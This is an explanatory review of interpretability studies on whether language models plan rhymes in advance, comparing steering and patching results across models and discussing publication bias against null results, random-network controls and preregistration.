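### Whether steering changes a plan or the prompt

Steering worked on the last word of the first line in every model, usually in the early layers. The activations there also represent the word itself, so it is hard to tell whether steering changed a plan. Subtracting the average activation for lines ending in "-ick" and adding the average for lines ending in "-ain" may only make the model treat "brick" as if it sounded like "rain". The model would then rhyme with the wrong word, as it would if someone had edited the prompt.

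A model that improvises would also change its final rhyme when the sound at the end of the first line is altered. It could write the second line without regard to the rhyme, check the first line just before the last word, and rhyme with the altered sound. The changed rhyme therefore shows that the model uses the sound at the end of the first line, as any rhyming model must, but not that it had already prepared its own ending.

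Regeneration partly answers this objection. With the first line removed, the words before the last one still lead to the new rhyme nearly as well as in ordinary couplets. They would not if the model used the altered sound only to choose the last word. So the rhyme sound influences at least some of the earlier words, in the direction that backward planning predicts.

In the ordinary version of the test, a first line about the moon may lead to a second line about the moon, which could end in "night" whether or not the model planned it. The steered version also deals with this problem, because the first line comes from a different rhyme family and its subject can't easily account for the new ending.

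But the steering vector may capture a theme as well as a sound, because many "-ight" words concern light and darkness. When the researchers steered a couplet about a bird's wing towards "-ight", Gemma 2 9B changed "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". The model may have chosen "bathed in a golden" to prepare for "light", or the vector may have pushed it towards the theme of light in general. Maar and colleagues limited the influence of single words by balancing the training lines in some families, but this doesn't remove a theme that most of the words share.

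Steering with features that respond to the sound of words also changed the rhyme in 832 of 1,000 lines for one prompt. Regenerating the last words of such lines, and comparing rhyme families with and without a common theme, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Regeneration also doesn't show when the preparation began. In the brick couplet, the original and steered endings are the same until "every trick" in the first and "sun and rain" in the second. A model that retrieved the rhyme sound only after writing "enduring" could still write "sun and rain" and pass the test. The bird couplet diverges earlier, after "Soaring above", so steering can affect more than the last two or three words.

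In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads account for much of the steering effect. Maar and colleagues copied the heads' activations from steered runs into unsteered ones at points in four couplets where the two versions diverged. This recovered 59% to 93% of the change in the model's preference between the endings. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually contribute significantly only towards its end. This looks much like the late lookup in Qwen-3.

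The line break is a better place to test for an early plan because it has no sound of its own. If steering there changes the rhyme, the model must have stored something about the rhyme in advance. Steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. A feature in Gemma 2 9B also suggests an early plan. It responds to words that rhyme with "night" and to the line break after the first line of a couplet, when a rhyme is still due, but not to the line break after the second line. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the words but not to the line break.

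The researchers also blocked attention in Gemma 3 27B to the last word of the first line and to the line break. The model rhymed and prepared for the rhyme well when it could attend to either one, but failed when it could attend to neither. The line break therefore stores enough information for Gemma 3 27B to rhyme without access to the word. The evidence for forward planning is much stronger in these two model sizes than in the other models, where it depends on changing the last word.

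These models may still store only a sound, not a specific word. Maar and colleagues tried to control the exact word by steering at the line break towards either "light" or "night", which rhyme. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, less than steering between rhyme families did. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.

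### How far the four studies conflict

| Study | Models | What counts as an early representation | Test of the words in between | Result on couplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A candidate word | They change when the candidate changes | Features for planned words in about half of the poems |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | A specific later token | They change and the later token disappears | No planning in one couplet |
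| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | A rhyme sound | The steered line leads to the new rhyme better than the original line does | Forward planning in larger models, little backward planning |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | A rhyme family | The line leads to the rhyme without the first line | Both halves of planning in every model |

Much of the conflict comes from how the studies define an early representation. The Haiku and Gemma-2-2B studies looked for a particular word the model had selected, while the other two accepted a sound that was already in the first line. Under the broader definition, the sound features in Gemma-2-2B might count as forward planning if steering them early changed the rhyme. Most of the 23 models have not been shown to select a word in advance, so the claim that planning is universal does not mean that they all do what Haiku did with "rabbit".

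Model size explains less of the disagreement between the two largest open-model studies, because both tested Qwen-3 8B and 14B. They probably disagree because they tested the words before the rhyme differently. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the model had only those words to go on, and even a weak hint of the rhyme in them could show. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering, so the model still had the target sound and depended less on those words. Both results could come from one mechanism, in which Qwen-3 looks up the sound partway through the second line and adapts a few words to it.

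The two groups also use different standards for success. Maar and colleagues count a shift from "an" towards "a" as evidence of planning, even if the model often still writes the wrong article. Hanna and Ameisen report planning features in smaller models too, but stress that only the 14B model succeeds consistently. Results from a small model can therefore support both Maar and colleagues' claim that planning is universal and Hanna and Ameisen's claim that it develops with scale.

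Size may matter more in the contrast between Haiku and Gemma-2-2B, but nobody can isolate its effect because the models also differ in training and researchers used different tools to search them for features. Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't run the stricter tests on it. They can look for planning at the line break in open models, and Jacopin's later experiments on small models focus there.

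## A 2026 search for the rhyme plan at the line break in small models

Steering Claude 3.5 Haiku at a single position changed its rhyme only when that position was the line break. In September 2026, Jacopin published a single-author preprint testing whether the same is true of four much smaller open models. Steering these models also worked at only one position, but it was just before the rhyme, and no test found a rhyme plan at the line break. Jacopin also reports the smallest effect that the most important tests could have detected.

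### Three claims about Haiku

Jacopin divides the Haiku finding into three claims:

1. Steering affects the rhyme at only one position.
2. That position is the line break before the new line.
3. Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

If steering works only just before the rhyme, the model may well be improvising, because steering at that point can change the next word even if the model has no plan. The finding is evidence of planning only because of the second and third claims.

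The models were Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, and Gemma 2 2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters. All four were base models, not trained to follow instructions. Jacopin used six public cross-layer transcoders from two developers to find features to steer. The largest has 2.5 million features, compared with 30 million in the one Anthropic used on Haiku. Most of the tests cover seven set-ups, each combining a model, a transcoder and a rhyme.

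Anthropic's researchers found their features by tracing back from a word Haiku had written. Jacopin had no tool to do this with these transcoders on a consumer graphics card, so he searched for features whose output vectors resemble the vectors of rhyming words. This search could find only features that directly promote rhyming words.

### One effective position

Small base models need an example of the pattern to rhyme. Gemma never rhymed when given only a single line, but rhymed 78% of the time when given an earlier couplet as well. The prompts were therefore four-line poems that stop just before the last word. In Gemma's poem, the third line ends with "about" and the fourth stops after "And found a hidden passage".

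Jacopin suppressed features for "-out" words, added a feature for "around", and measured how likely Gemma was to write "around" next. He repeated this at every position in the prompt and at eight strengths. The probability rose from about 5 in 100 million to 48% when he intervened at the last token, but did not change when he intervened at the three line breaks.

The peak fell on the last token in six of the seven set-ups and one token earlier in the other. However, only the Gemma and Llama set-ups had effects large enough to change the text often, with the probability reaching as high as 85%. In the five Qwen set-ups, it reached 0.9% once and otherwise stayed below 0.0005%.

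The effect of steering seems to depend more on the transcoder than on the model. On the same Qwen model and rhyme, steering multiplied the probability of the target word by 33,860 with one transcoder and by 5.4 with another. With the first transcoder, steering a different feature for the same rhyme multiplied it by only 3.5. The weak results on Qwen may therefore reflect the available features and be weak evidence about how Qwen rhymes.

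Jacopin also reanalysed 444 older tests on Gemma and Llama, each pairing a poem with a replacement word. He counted an effect as detectable if the best position raised the word's probability to more than ten times its median across all positions. This happened in 247 tests, and the best position was always the last token. At the line breaks, the probability never exceeded 3.3 times the median. The other 197 tests had no detectable effect at any position, so they are not evidence about the line break in particular.

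### Why the last token has an advantage

A reviewer of an earlier version objected that these sweeps might not locate a decision. A transformer computes its next-word scores from the last position only. A vector added there acts on the scores directly, while one added at an earlier position can affect them only if attention carries it forward. Any feature that writes a word should therefore work best at the last token, regardless of where the model chooses its rhyme.

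To test this, Jacopin replaced the chosen feature with ten random ones in each of three set-ups. The reviewer was right about the location, because most of the random features also had their largest effect at the last token, where each raised the probability of the word it promotes most. This happened in 10 of 10 draws on Gemma, 9 of 10 on Llama and 6 of 10 on Qwen.

The size of the effect was more specific to the chosen features. The best random feature raised the probability of its word to 0.0004% on Gemma and 0.3% on Llama, compared with 48% and 85% for the chosen features. On Qwen, the chosen feature was only four times as effective as the best random one. The procedure produced no comparable peak on copies of Gemma with random or shuffled weights, so the software alone was not creating the effect.

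An effect at a single position is therefore poor evidence of planning if that position comes right before the output. This objection doesn't apply in the same way to the Haiku finding, because the effect there appears only at the line break, several words earlier, and the last token's advantage can't explain it.

### Active features at the line break

Steering at the line break could also fail because the researcher chose the wrong features, so Jacopin examined every active feature at the three line breaks, at two positions in the middle of lines, and at the last token. He counted a feature as plan-like if its output vector pointed to the coming rhyme. If the model stored its rhyme at the line break, such features should be more common there than in the middle of a line.

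On Gemma, none of the active features at the line breaks were plan-like, compared with 0.28% in mid-line. On Llama, 1.02% were plan-like at the line breaks and 2.06% in mid-line. In three of the five Qwen set-ups, the rate was slightly higher at the line break (for example, 0.758% compared with 0.692%), although Jacopin writes that it never exceeds the mid-line rate. With only one poem per set-up, differences this small could easily be chance.

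In one of these Qwen set-ups, two features for the poem's own rhyme were active at line breaks, as expected if the model plans its rhymes. Suppressing them there while adding the replacement feature did not change the replacement word's probability. But steering had little effect at any position in this set-up, so the null result is weak evidence that the two features have no role in the rhyme.

Like the feature search, this count can miss plans because it identifies them only by the words that a feature promotes. The set-ups also differ from that of the Haiku experiment, where the researchers suppressed features that were active at the line break. Jacopin's features were inactive at the last token, so suppressing them there only pushed the model away from certain words.

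### Steering while the model writes a whole line

Jacopin cut the poems off after the third line, because a model with only the last word left to write has little to plan. He steered at that line break and let the models write the whole fourth line. The experiment had 36 runs of 240 lines each, or 8,640 lines. He left a quarter of the lines unsteered, suppressed the old rhyme and added a new word in another quarter, and made only one of these changes in the rest.

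The table compares the unsteered lines with those that had both changes. The detection limit is the lowest observed rate of new rhymes that would have been distinguishable from the unsteered rate.

| Model and transcoder | Lines per condition | Steered lines that open with the added word | New rhyme, unsteered | New rhyme, steered | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | 720 | 703 | 21 | 38 | 6.1% |
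| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million features | 720 | 366 | 0 | 0 | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 540 | 470 | 0 | 4 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 180 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5.0% |

With the smaller transcoder, Gemma almost always wrote "around" as the first word of the line. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which opens with the added word but ends with the poem's original rhyme. Across all four set-ups, the added word appeared in 1,545 fully steered lines and came first in 1,540 of them.

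At the line break, the feature affects the next word, as it did just before the rhyme, but here that is the first word of the new line. In Haiku, a feature added at the line break could determine the last word of the new line. This difference shows that these features do not act as plans in Gemma and Llama. The models may still have plans, since a feature that means "say 'around' now" may have little to do with how a model represents a word it will write later.

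Jacopin describes the steering as strong but short-lived, which fits Gemma and Llama but not Qwen. In Qwen, the added word opened only one line in 180. Since the steering hardly worked even on the next word, its failure to change the rhyme is not very informative.

The detection limits for Gemma and Llama are far below the 70% success rate that Anthropic reported for Haiku, but the results come from only four poems on Gemma and three on Llama.

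### A success that came from the counting rule

Gemma's increase from 21 to 38 lines with the new rhyme looks like a modest success for steering. But Jacopin noticed that a line could count as a success simply by repeating the added word. If steering makes Gemma open a line with "around", and Gemma later ends the line with "around" again, the rule counts a new rhyme. He recounted the lines under stricter rules:

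| Rule for counting a new rhyme | Unsteered | Steered | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last word belongs to the "-ound" family | 21 | 38 | 0.03 |
| The last word also is not "around" itself | 17 | 23 | 0.42 |
| "Around" does not occur before the last word | 20 | 4 | 0.001 |
| The line also has at least four different words and repeats none three times | 20 | 0 | below 0.001 |
| The line has at least five different words and repeats none | 15 | 0 | below 0.001 |
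| "Around" does not occur anywhere in the line | 17 | 0 | below 0.001 |

The apparent success disappears when lines ending in "around" are excluded. Under the stricter rules, it becomes a significant fall, and Jacopin concludes that steering removes new rhymes that Gemma would have produced without it.

The p-values make the fall look much more convincing than it is. The strictest rule excludes every line containing "around", whatever its last word, which removes 703 of the 720 steered lines and leaves 17. Among unsteered lines without "around", 17 of 715 ended in the new rhyme. At that rate, the 17 remaining steered lines would contain about 0.4 new rhymes, so finding none is expected if steering had no effect on the ending.

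The second rule is fairer because it excludes repetitions of "around" at the end of a line without discarding almost every steered line. The rise from 17 to 23 could easily have occurred by chance. The recount therefore removes the evidence that steering at the line break moved the rhyme, but it doesn't show that steering suppressed rhymes. Jacopin chose the stricter rules after seeing the data and calls this analysis exploratory.

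### Patching without a transcoder

These tests all rely on transcoder features, so Jacopin ended with the patching experiment that replaces Gemma's entire residual stream at the line break. He used pairs of poems whose first three lines were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each poem. If the poems had differed in other ways, the patch could also have carried over their subject or style, which alone might have changed the rhyme.

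This test was possible only with Gemma, which rhymed in 20 to 42% of lines on poems of this form. Llama rhymed in at most 8%, too few to detect a change of rhyme.

Jacopin used seven combinations of poems, repeated each with three random seeds, and had Gemma write 60 lines each time, for 1,260 lines per condition. Without patching, 4 lines ended in the other poem's rhyme, compared with 11 when patching every layer (p = 0.12) and 10 when patching one layer at a time. Gemma kept the poem's own rhyme in 384 patched lines and 357 unpatched ones. A patch that fully transferred the rhyme should have produced a few hundred lines with the new rhyme, since Gemma normally produces the right rhyme in about 28% of lines.

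The detection limit of 1.4% corresponds to 18 lines, the smallest count whose 95% interval lies entirely above the interval for 4 lines. If the true rate were exactly 1.4%, the count would be below 18 about half the time, so the experiment could reliably detect only rates of about 2% or more. A very small effect is possible, but the line break is clearly not the main source of Gemma's rhymes on these poems.

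With the patch, the new line opened with the last word of the other poem's third line 33 times, compared with 4 times without it. The activations at the line break also differed measurably between the two poems in a pair. So these activations contain some information about the word before the line break, but Gemma does not appear to use it for the rhyme.

Jacopin ran three checks on the method:

- Patching a poem with its own activations changed nothing.
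- Patching a mid-line position where the two poems are identical also changed nothing. An earlier version of the experiment had failed this check, which revealed an error in the code.
- Patching from a poem with the same rhyme did not significantly change how often Gemma rhymed (114 of 420 lines, compared with 136 without patching).

### The route through the last word

Patching the line break leaves the last word of the third line intact, so Gemma could still look up the sound there late in the fourth line, as the larger Qwen-3 models do, or even prepare its rhyme at that word. Jacopin does not list this limitation, but it follows from the design of the experiment. The null result at the line break therefore can't show that Gemma chooses a rhyme only at the end of the line.

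*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) provides direct evidence for this route in other models. Ma and Rui patched both positions in 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They used five pairs of first lines that differed in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and generated 20 completions for each pair. The table gives the share of completions with the new rhyme when they patched every layer.

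| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

In most of these models, the new line takes its rhyme from the last word of the previous one and hardly responds to changes at the line break. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2 2B, but their results for the smallest Qwen and Llama models agree with Jacopin's. (The 7% for Qwen3 0.6B may just be chance, because they give no unpatched rate to compare it with.)

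As with steering at the last word, the high rates in the middle column show that the models use the word's sound, but not that they store a plan there.

Gemma 3 27B is the exception. Patching the last word works in its early layers but becomes much less effective around layer 30 of 62, where patching the line break begins to work. At the best single layer, patching the line break produced the new rhyme in 63% of completions. Ma and Rui traced this change to five attention heads that copy information from the last word to the line break. Patching only the information these heads copied produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions. So patching can detect a representation of the rhyme at the line break if the model uses one, which makes Jacopin's null result on Gemma 2 2B more informative.

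Jacopin suggests that planning at the line break may appear only in models larger than those he tested, and he estimates that Haiku is hundreds of times larger. His results can't test this, but Ma and Rui's results make it unlikely that size is the whole explanation. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B are both larger than Gemma 3 27B, yet neither uses information from the line break to choose its rhyme. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had strong effects only in Gemma models, one of which had just 9 billion parameters. Training or architecture may therefore matter as much as size.

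In the largest Qwen and Llama models, Ma and Rui's probes could predict the rhyme from the line break, even though patching that position had almost no effect. A study that relied on probes alone would probably have reported a plan there.

Blocking attention to the last word of the third line, as Maar and colleagues did in Gemma 3 27B, could help examine the remaining route in Gemma 2 2B. Patching the last word and the line break separately and then together would show whether either can compensate for the other. Neither test would show when Gemma selects a particular word, though.

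### From "refuted" to "not recovered"

Jacopin had submitted an earlier version to a reproducibility track at BlackboxNLP, a workshop whose 2026 challenge is to check published results against random baselines and in new settings. That version concluded that the tested models improvise their rhymes. Its whole-line test used one poem per set-up and 20 lines per condition.

The reviewers argued that this evidence did not refute planning and asked what size of effect the test could have detected. Jacopin accepted the criticism and reran the experiment with more poems and lines. He noticed only then that the added word was appearing at the start of the lines. The larger experiment also did not reproduce a drop in Llama's normal rhyme rate that he had reported earlier. In the September version, he writes that he did "not recover" a plan at the line break, and he treats improvisation as the simplest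 explanation but not as a finding.

Jacopin first reported a positive result. In March 2026, the *Roadmap* (2026) for his software, candle-mi, counted "two successful replications" of the Haiku steering experiment. In April, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) described a planning site in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. But steering had worked at the last prompt token, not at the line break. A corrected version from July calls the last prompt token a "commitment site" and states that the line break has no causal effect on the rhyme in these models.

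The July correction also covers an error in the code. A transcoder computes feature activations from the residual stream just before the feedforward block, but Jacopin's program used the residual stream just after it. The program therefore gave three rhyme features activations of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36 at Gemma's last token. With the correct input, all three were exactly zero. Jacopin found the error by checking whether the transcoder could reproduce the block's output, which it did well from the correct input and very badly from the wrong one. The steering results did not depend on these measurements.

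The April paper also concluded too much from a null result. Jacopin had steered Gemma's rhymes by using a cross-layer transcoder to suppress one rhyme and add another. Six methods that didn't do this failed to redirect the rhymes, and he concluded that planning was invisible without such steering. However, he counted a method as successful only if it made the intended word Gemma's top prediction. One of the six, activation patching, never did so, but it strongly weakened Gemma's original choice. The corrected version limits the conclusion to the six methods as he applied them and cites Maar and colleagues, who changed rhymes with simple steering vectors.

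The code and data for the September study are public, but nobody appears to have published a reply or an independent replication by early October 2026.

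## How often null results on planning are reported

Jacopin found no rhyme plan and published the result. Other researchers may have searched for plans and found nothing without publishing the result. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens, either for planning or for interpretability research as a whole. Counting the known papers can't give a rate because it leaves out the unpublished studies. The available measurements come from other sciences and from one specialised area of machine learning.

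### Rates in other fields

Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. The measurement of this bias in the field closest to interpretability concerns neural networks that solve the equations of fluid flow. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, read the abstracts of a random sample of papers on solving such equations with machine learning. Of the 232 abstracts that reported positive or negative experimental results, 220 reported only positive results, 12 reported both, and none reported only negative results. The 95% upper confidence limit on the share of purely negative abstracts is therefore about 1.3%.

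McGreivy and Hakim give reasons to doubt that the methods' success explains why negative results are rare. Of 82 papers that compared a network's speed with that of a standard solver, 76 claimed that the network was faster. Of those 76, 60 made an unfair comparison, for example by running the standard solver at much higher accuracy than the network.

McGreivy and Hakim also compared these 76 papers with 60 papers on a technique that researchers know to be slower than standard solvers. In the first group, 80% of abstracts mentioned speed or computing requirements relative to standard solvers, compared with 8% in the second. Only 12% of the second group gave the comparison anywhere in the paper. They call this evidence of biased reporting, not proof. All of these papers were published, so negative results can also be left out of published papers.

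Psychology offers a more direct comparison. For a registered report, a journal agrees to publish a study on the strength of its question and method, before anyone knows the result. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers but only 44% of 71 registered reports. If both groups tested equally plausible hypotheses, positive results were about 30 times as likely as negative ones to get into an ordinary paper:

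(0.96 / 0.04) ÷ (0.44 / 0.56) ≈ 30.5

That figure is rough, since researchers may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they doubt. But such a strong preference for positive results would badly distort the published record. If one in ten searches for planning succeeded, and successes were 30 times as likely to be published, 77% of the published searches would report a plan. Nobody knows whether interpretability research favors positive results nearly this strongly.

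Plushcap's *What we learned by reproducing 2200 papers from ICML* summarizes a 2026 hackathon in which participants used coding agents to check claims from 2,226 conference papers. Automated judging found at least one false or contested claim in 23% of the papers, though some of the supposed refutations turned out to be wrong. This figure measures how often published claims fail a check, not how often null results go unpublished.

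### Titles, abstracts and bodies

The following comparisons come from selected papers, not a representative sample, so they show what can happen but not how common it is.

The title of Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives only the positive finding, but the abstract also reports that even large models "seldom plan far ahead" in couplets, and one section is headed "Qwen-3 use little planning when completing couplets". However, their experiment on Dong and colleagues' animal probes, which gave a null result on that group's planning claim, is in an appendix. This may be just a matter of space, since some of their own successes are in appendices too.

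Cruz claims in the abstract that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead, but in the body calls the probe's accuracy for the seventh move "considerably low, but still non-negligible". Seven moves is the greatest distance at which Cruz detected anything, and the abstract doesn't indicate how weak the signal was there. Cruz does mention in the abstract that look-ahead depends heavily on the position, but leaves out that the opponent's moves showed no direct effect, a result that matters at least as much to whether Leela works through a line of play.

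Jacopin reports the null result in the abstract, with the counts from the patching experiment and the smallest rate the experiment could have detected. He also calls the result there a "boundary condition rather than a refutation".

Some negative findings appear in paper titles, such as *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Both papers replace the explanation they reject, the first with a bag of heuristics and the second with a learned shortcut. Nainani and colleagues had only a working hypothesis about how Gemma-2-2B found its rhyme, and they reported their null result on the carrot couplet as one case in a paper about a method for detecting plans. It is probably easier to write a paper about an alternative mechanism than about a failed search.

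### Reasons to publish a null result, or not to

Researchers can have good reasons for holding back a null result. A failed search has several possible causes besides the absence of a plan, and ruling out each one takes another experiment. By contrast, one convincing intervention is enough to show that a model can plan.

Null results are even harder to interpret when the original model is closed. Outsiders have to test claims about Claude 3.5 Haiku on other models, and the models Jacopin used were far smaller, with transcoders 10 to 2,000 times narrower than Anthropic's. Defenders of the original claim can plausibly attribute any failure to replicate it to these differences.

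Researchers may also gain little from reporting null results. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, describes a researcher who discovered that a new training algorithm had beaten a badly tuned competitor. He reported this only on Twitter because he thought the research community would not value a paper about it. The position paper also mentions that a published critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a network) has 2% as many citations as the original. It acknowledges that much of its evidence is anecdotal.

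Researchers also have an incentive to publish sceptical results about famous claims, because such results attract readers. A sceptical paper with only 2% as many citations as the famous paper it examines may still be cited more than an ordinary paper. Jacopin calls Anthropic's steering experiment "an attractive target", since it produced a precise prediction that nobody outside the company had fully checked. This incentive can also encourage overstatement, and the earlier version of his study did claim too much.

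The two incentives probably affect different studies. A failure to find rhyme planning like Haiku's in another model is worth publishing because the rabbit example is well known, but a null result is much more likely to stay unpublished if nobody has made claims about planning in that task. The known null results are therefore a poor guide to how often searches for planning fail.

### The example of sparse autoencoders

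The reporting of negative results changed in research on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into more readable features. In early 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues wrote in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on whether these tools help with practical tasks, and that they knew of two. Their study added a third, finding that probes trained on the features did not consistently outperform ordinary probes across 113 datasets.

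Kantamneni and Engels had published a more favourable post a few months earlier. Their follow-up, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, called the new results "substantially more negative". The paper reporting those results appeared in the main proceedings of ICML 2025, so a thorough negative study can get into a leading machine-learning conference.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has published negative results less formally. In a 2025 forum post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Partly because of this, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It published the result as a post because it did not consider it a good fit for a paper. An earlier progress update from the team also included replications and negative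 results that did not meet its own bar for a paper.

The post attracted a lot of attention, and the forum's curators promoted it partly because it reported negative results. But readers disagreed about what it showed. Sam Marks argued in the comments that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not have produced better probes, so the test provided little evidence about sparse autoencoders in particular. Another commenter recalled that some 2023 findings about simpler methods had appeared only as one figure in a paper on representation engineering, and he thought in hindsight that they might have deserved their own paper.

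*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) refers to "a growing number of negative results". Researchers may have run more tests of sparse autoencoders, or may just have published more of them. Planning research has not had a comparable run of negative papers, but it also has fewer studies, so the absence is hard to interpret.

### Venues for negative results

Machine-learning researchers have tried for years to create outlets for negative results. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) mentions a 2017 workshop on negative results in computer vision and proposes that reviewers judge papers without seeing the results. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has hosted a workshop for unexpected failures called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" An online journal publishes negative results in language processing and machine learning, but *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine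 Learning* (2024) notes that it had seen little activity in recent years, so creating an outlet is not enough to bring in papers.

Schaeffer and colleagues want large conferences to give critical work the same standing as other research. Under their proposal, critiques would go through peer review, and the original authors could take part. They chose the term "refutations and critiques" over "reproducibility" because a result may be reproducible even if its interpretation is misleading. This applies to planning, where another group might reproduce a probe's accuracy exactly and still doubt that the model uses the information the probe detects.

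Two new tracks in 2026 partly address the lack of venues for null results. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* for its 2026 workshop includes a special track on reproducibility and reliability in interpretability, for which Jacopin wrote his study. The organisers explicitly invite negative results and note that such work often lacks a venue because its scope is narrow. They present the challenge as a way to enrich earlier work, not to question its validity.

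NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces that a long-running reproducibility challenge will become an official track at the December conference. The organisers value a careful failure to reproduce a result as much as a confirmation. Authors must first get their papers accepted by the journal *TMLR*, so the track adds visibility to work that has already passed review. Author notifications are due on 7 October 2026, so it is too early to tell whether either track will lead to more reports of null results on planning.

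### Dead salmon and random networks

Unpublished failures matter most when a method can easily produce a positive finding by chance. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some gave positive results by chance.

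Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has a similar problem. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to an untrained version of the language model BERT with random weights. Some components of its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A search for plans could go wrong in the same way. If a model had no plan, about 26 of 520 tests (20 positions in each of 26 layers) would pass that threshold by chance.

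Correcting for the number of tests removes these lucky hits, but other false findings survive. A random network still carries traces of its input, so a probe can detect a positive review from the words in it even if the network has computed nothing useful. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing the trained network with randomized copies of itself. The researcher applies the same method to B copies and counts the number k that score at least as well as the trained network. Then

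p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Twenty copies can be enough to pass the usual threshold of 0.05, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

They ran this test on the trained BERT, using 100 randomized copies for comparison. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the randomized copies at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, it could distinguish them only at the middle layers.

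They also tested a published finding that a language model's activations encode the latitude and longitude of places. In Pythia-160M, a probe explained about 45% of the variation in these coordinates using only the word vectors, before any layer had processed them. Probes on the final layers still did significantly better than probes on randomized layers, so the model adds something to what its word vectors contain.

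Probes for planning need this control for the same reason. If a story's setting makes a fox likely, a randomized network that processes the story may retain enough information about the setting for a probe to predict the fox. Jenner and colleagues' probe for Leela's third move did far better on the trained network than on a random one, so its result is clearly not this kind of artifact.

Passing the test does not establish planning, though, because a network trained to continue 0, 2, 4, 6 could pass easily. The test also can't show how often a method misses a real plan. Measuring that requires the opposite control, a network known to prepare for later outputs, such as the one Wu and colleagues trained to store sines for later use.

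Méloux and colleagues consider redundancy a deeper problem. In their example, two components each copy the input, and either can turn the output on. Two researchers could therefore publish different explanations with equally good evidence. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to switch on one component while the input is off.

### Preregistration and detection limits

Researchers preregister an experiment by publishing their plan before collecting data. In a study of rhyme, they would specify the model, the prompts, the position and strength of the intervention, and the rule for counting a new rhyme. The counting rule alone can determine the outcome, as it did when Jacopin recounted his steered lines.

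A public register would also supply the missing denominator, because anyone could count the registered searches for planning and check how many had led to a paper. Registered reports would go further, because publication would no longer depend on the result. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that machine-learning journals and conferences accept them. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) made a similar case and noted that early feedback would be especially useful now that experiments use so much computing power.

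Preregistration would be easier to evade in interpretability than in psychology, because many experiments on small open models are quick and a researcher could run one before registering it. Preregistration also suits tests of specific claims better than open-ended searches, which is how many discoveries about networks begin. It also would not improve the method, since a preregistered test at the wrong position will still miss the plan.

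Researchers can state a detection limit without any new institution. Readers can then tell whether the experiment would have detected an effect as large as the one in Haiku. Stating the limit also counters the objection that the test was too weak, which may make a null result easier to publish.

Papers that report planning would benefit from the same habit. If Cruz's abstract had given the probe's accuracy on the seventh move alongside the accuracy for a random network, readers could have seen at once how little of Leela's look-ahead extends to that move.
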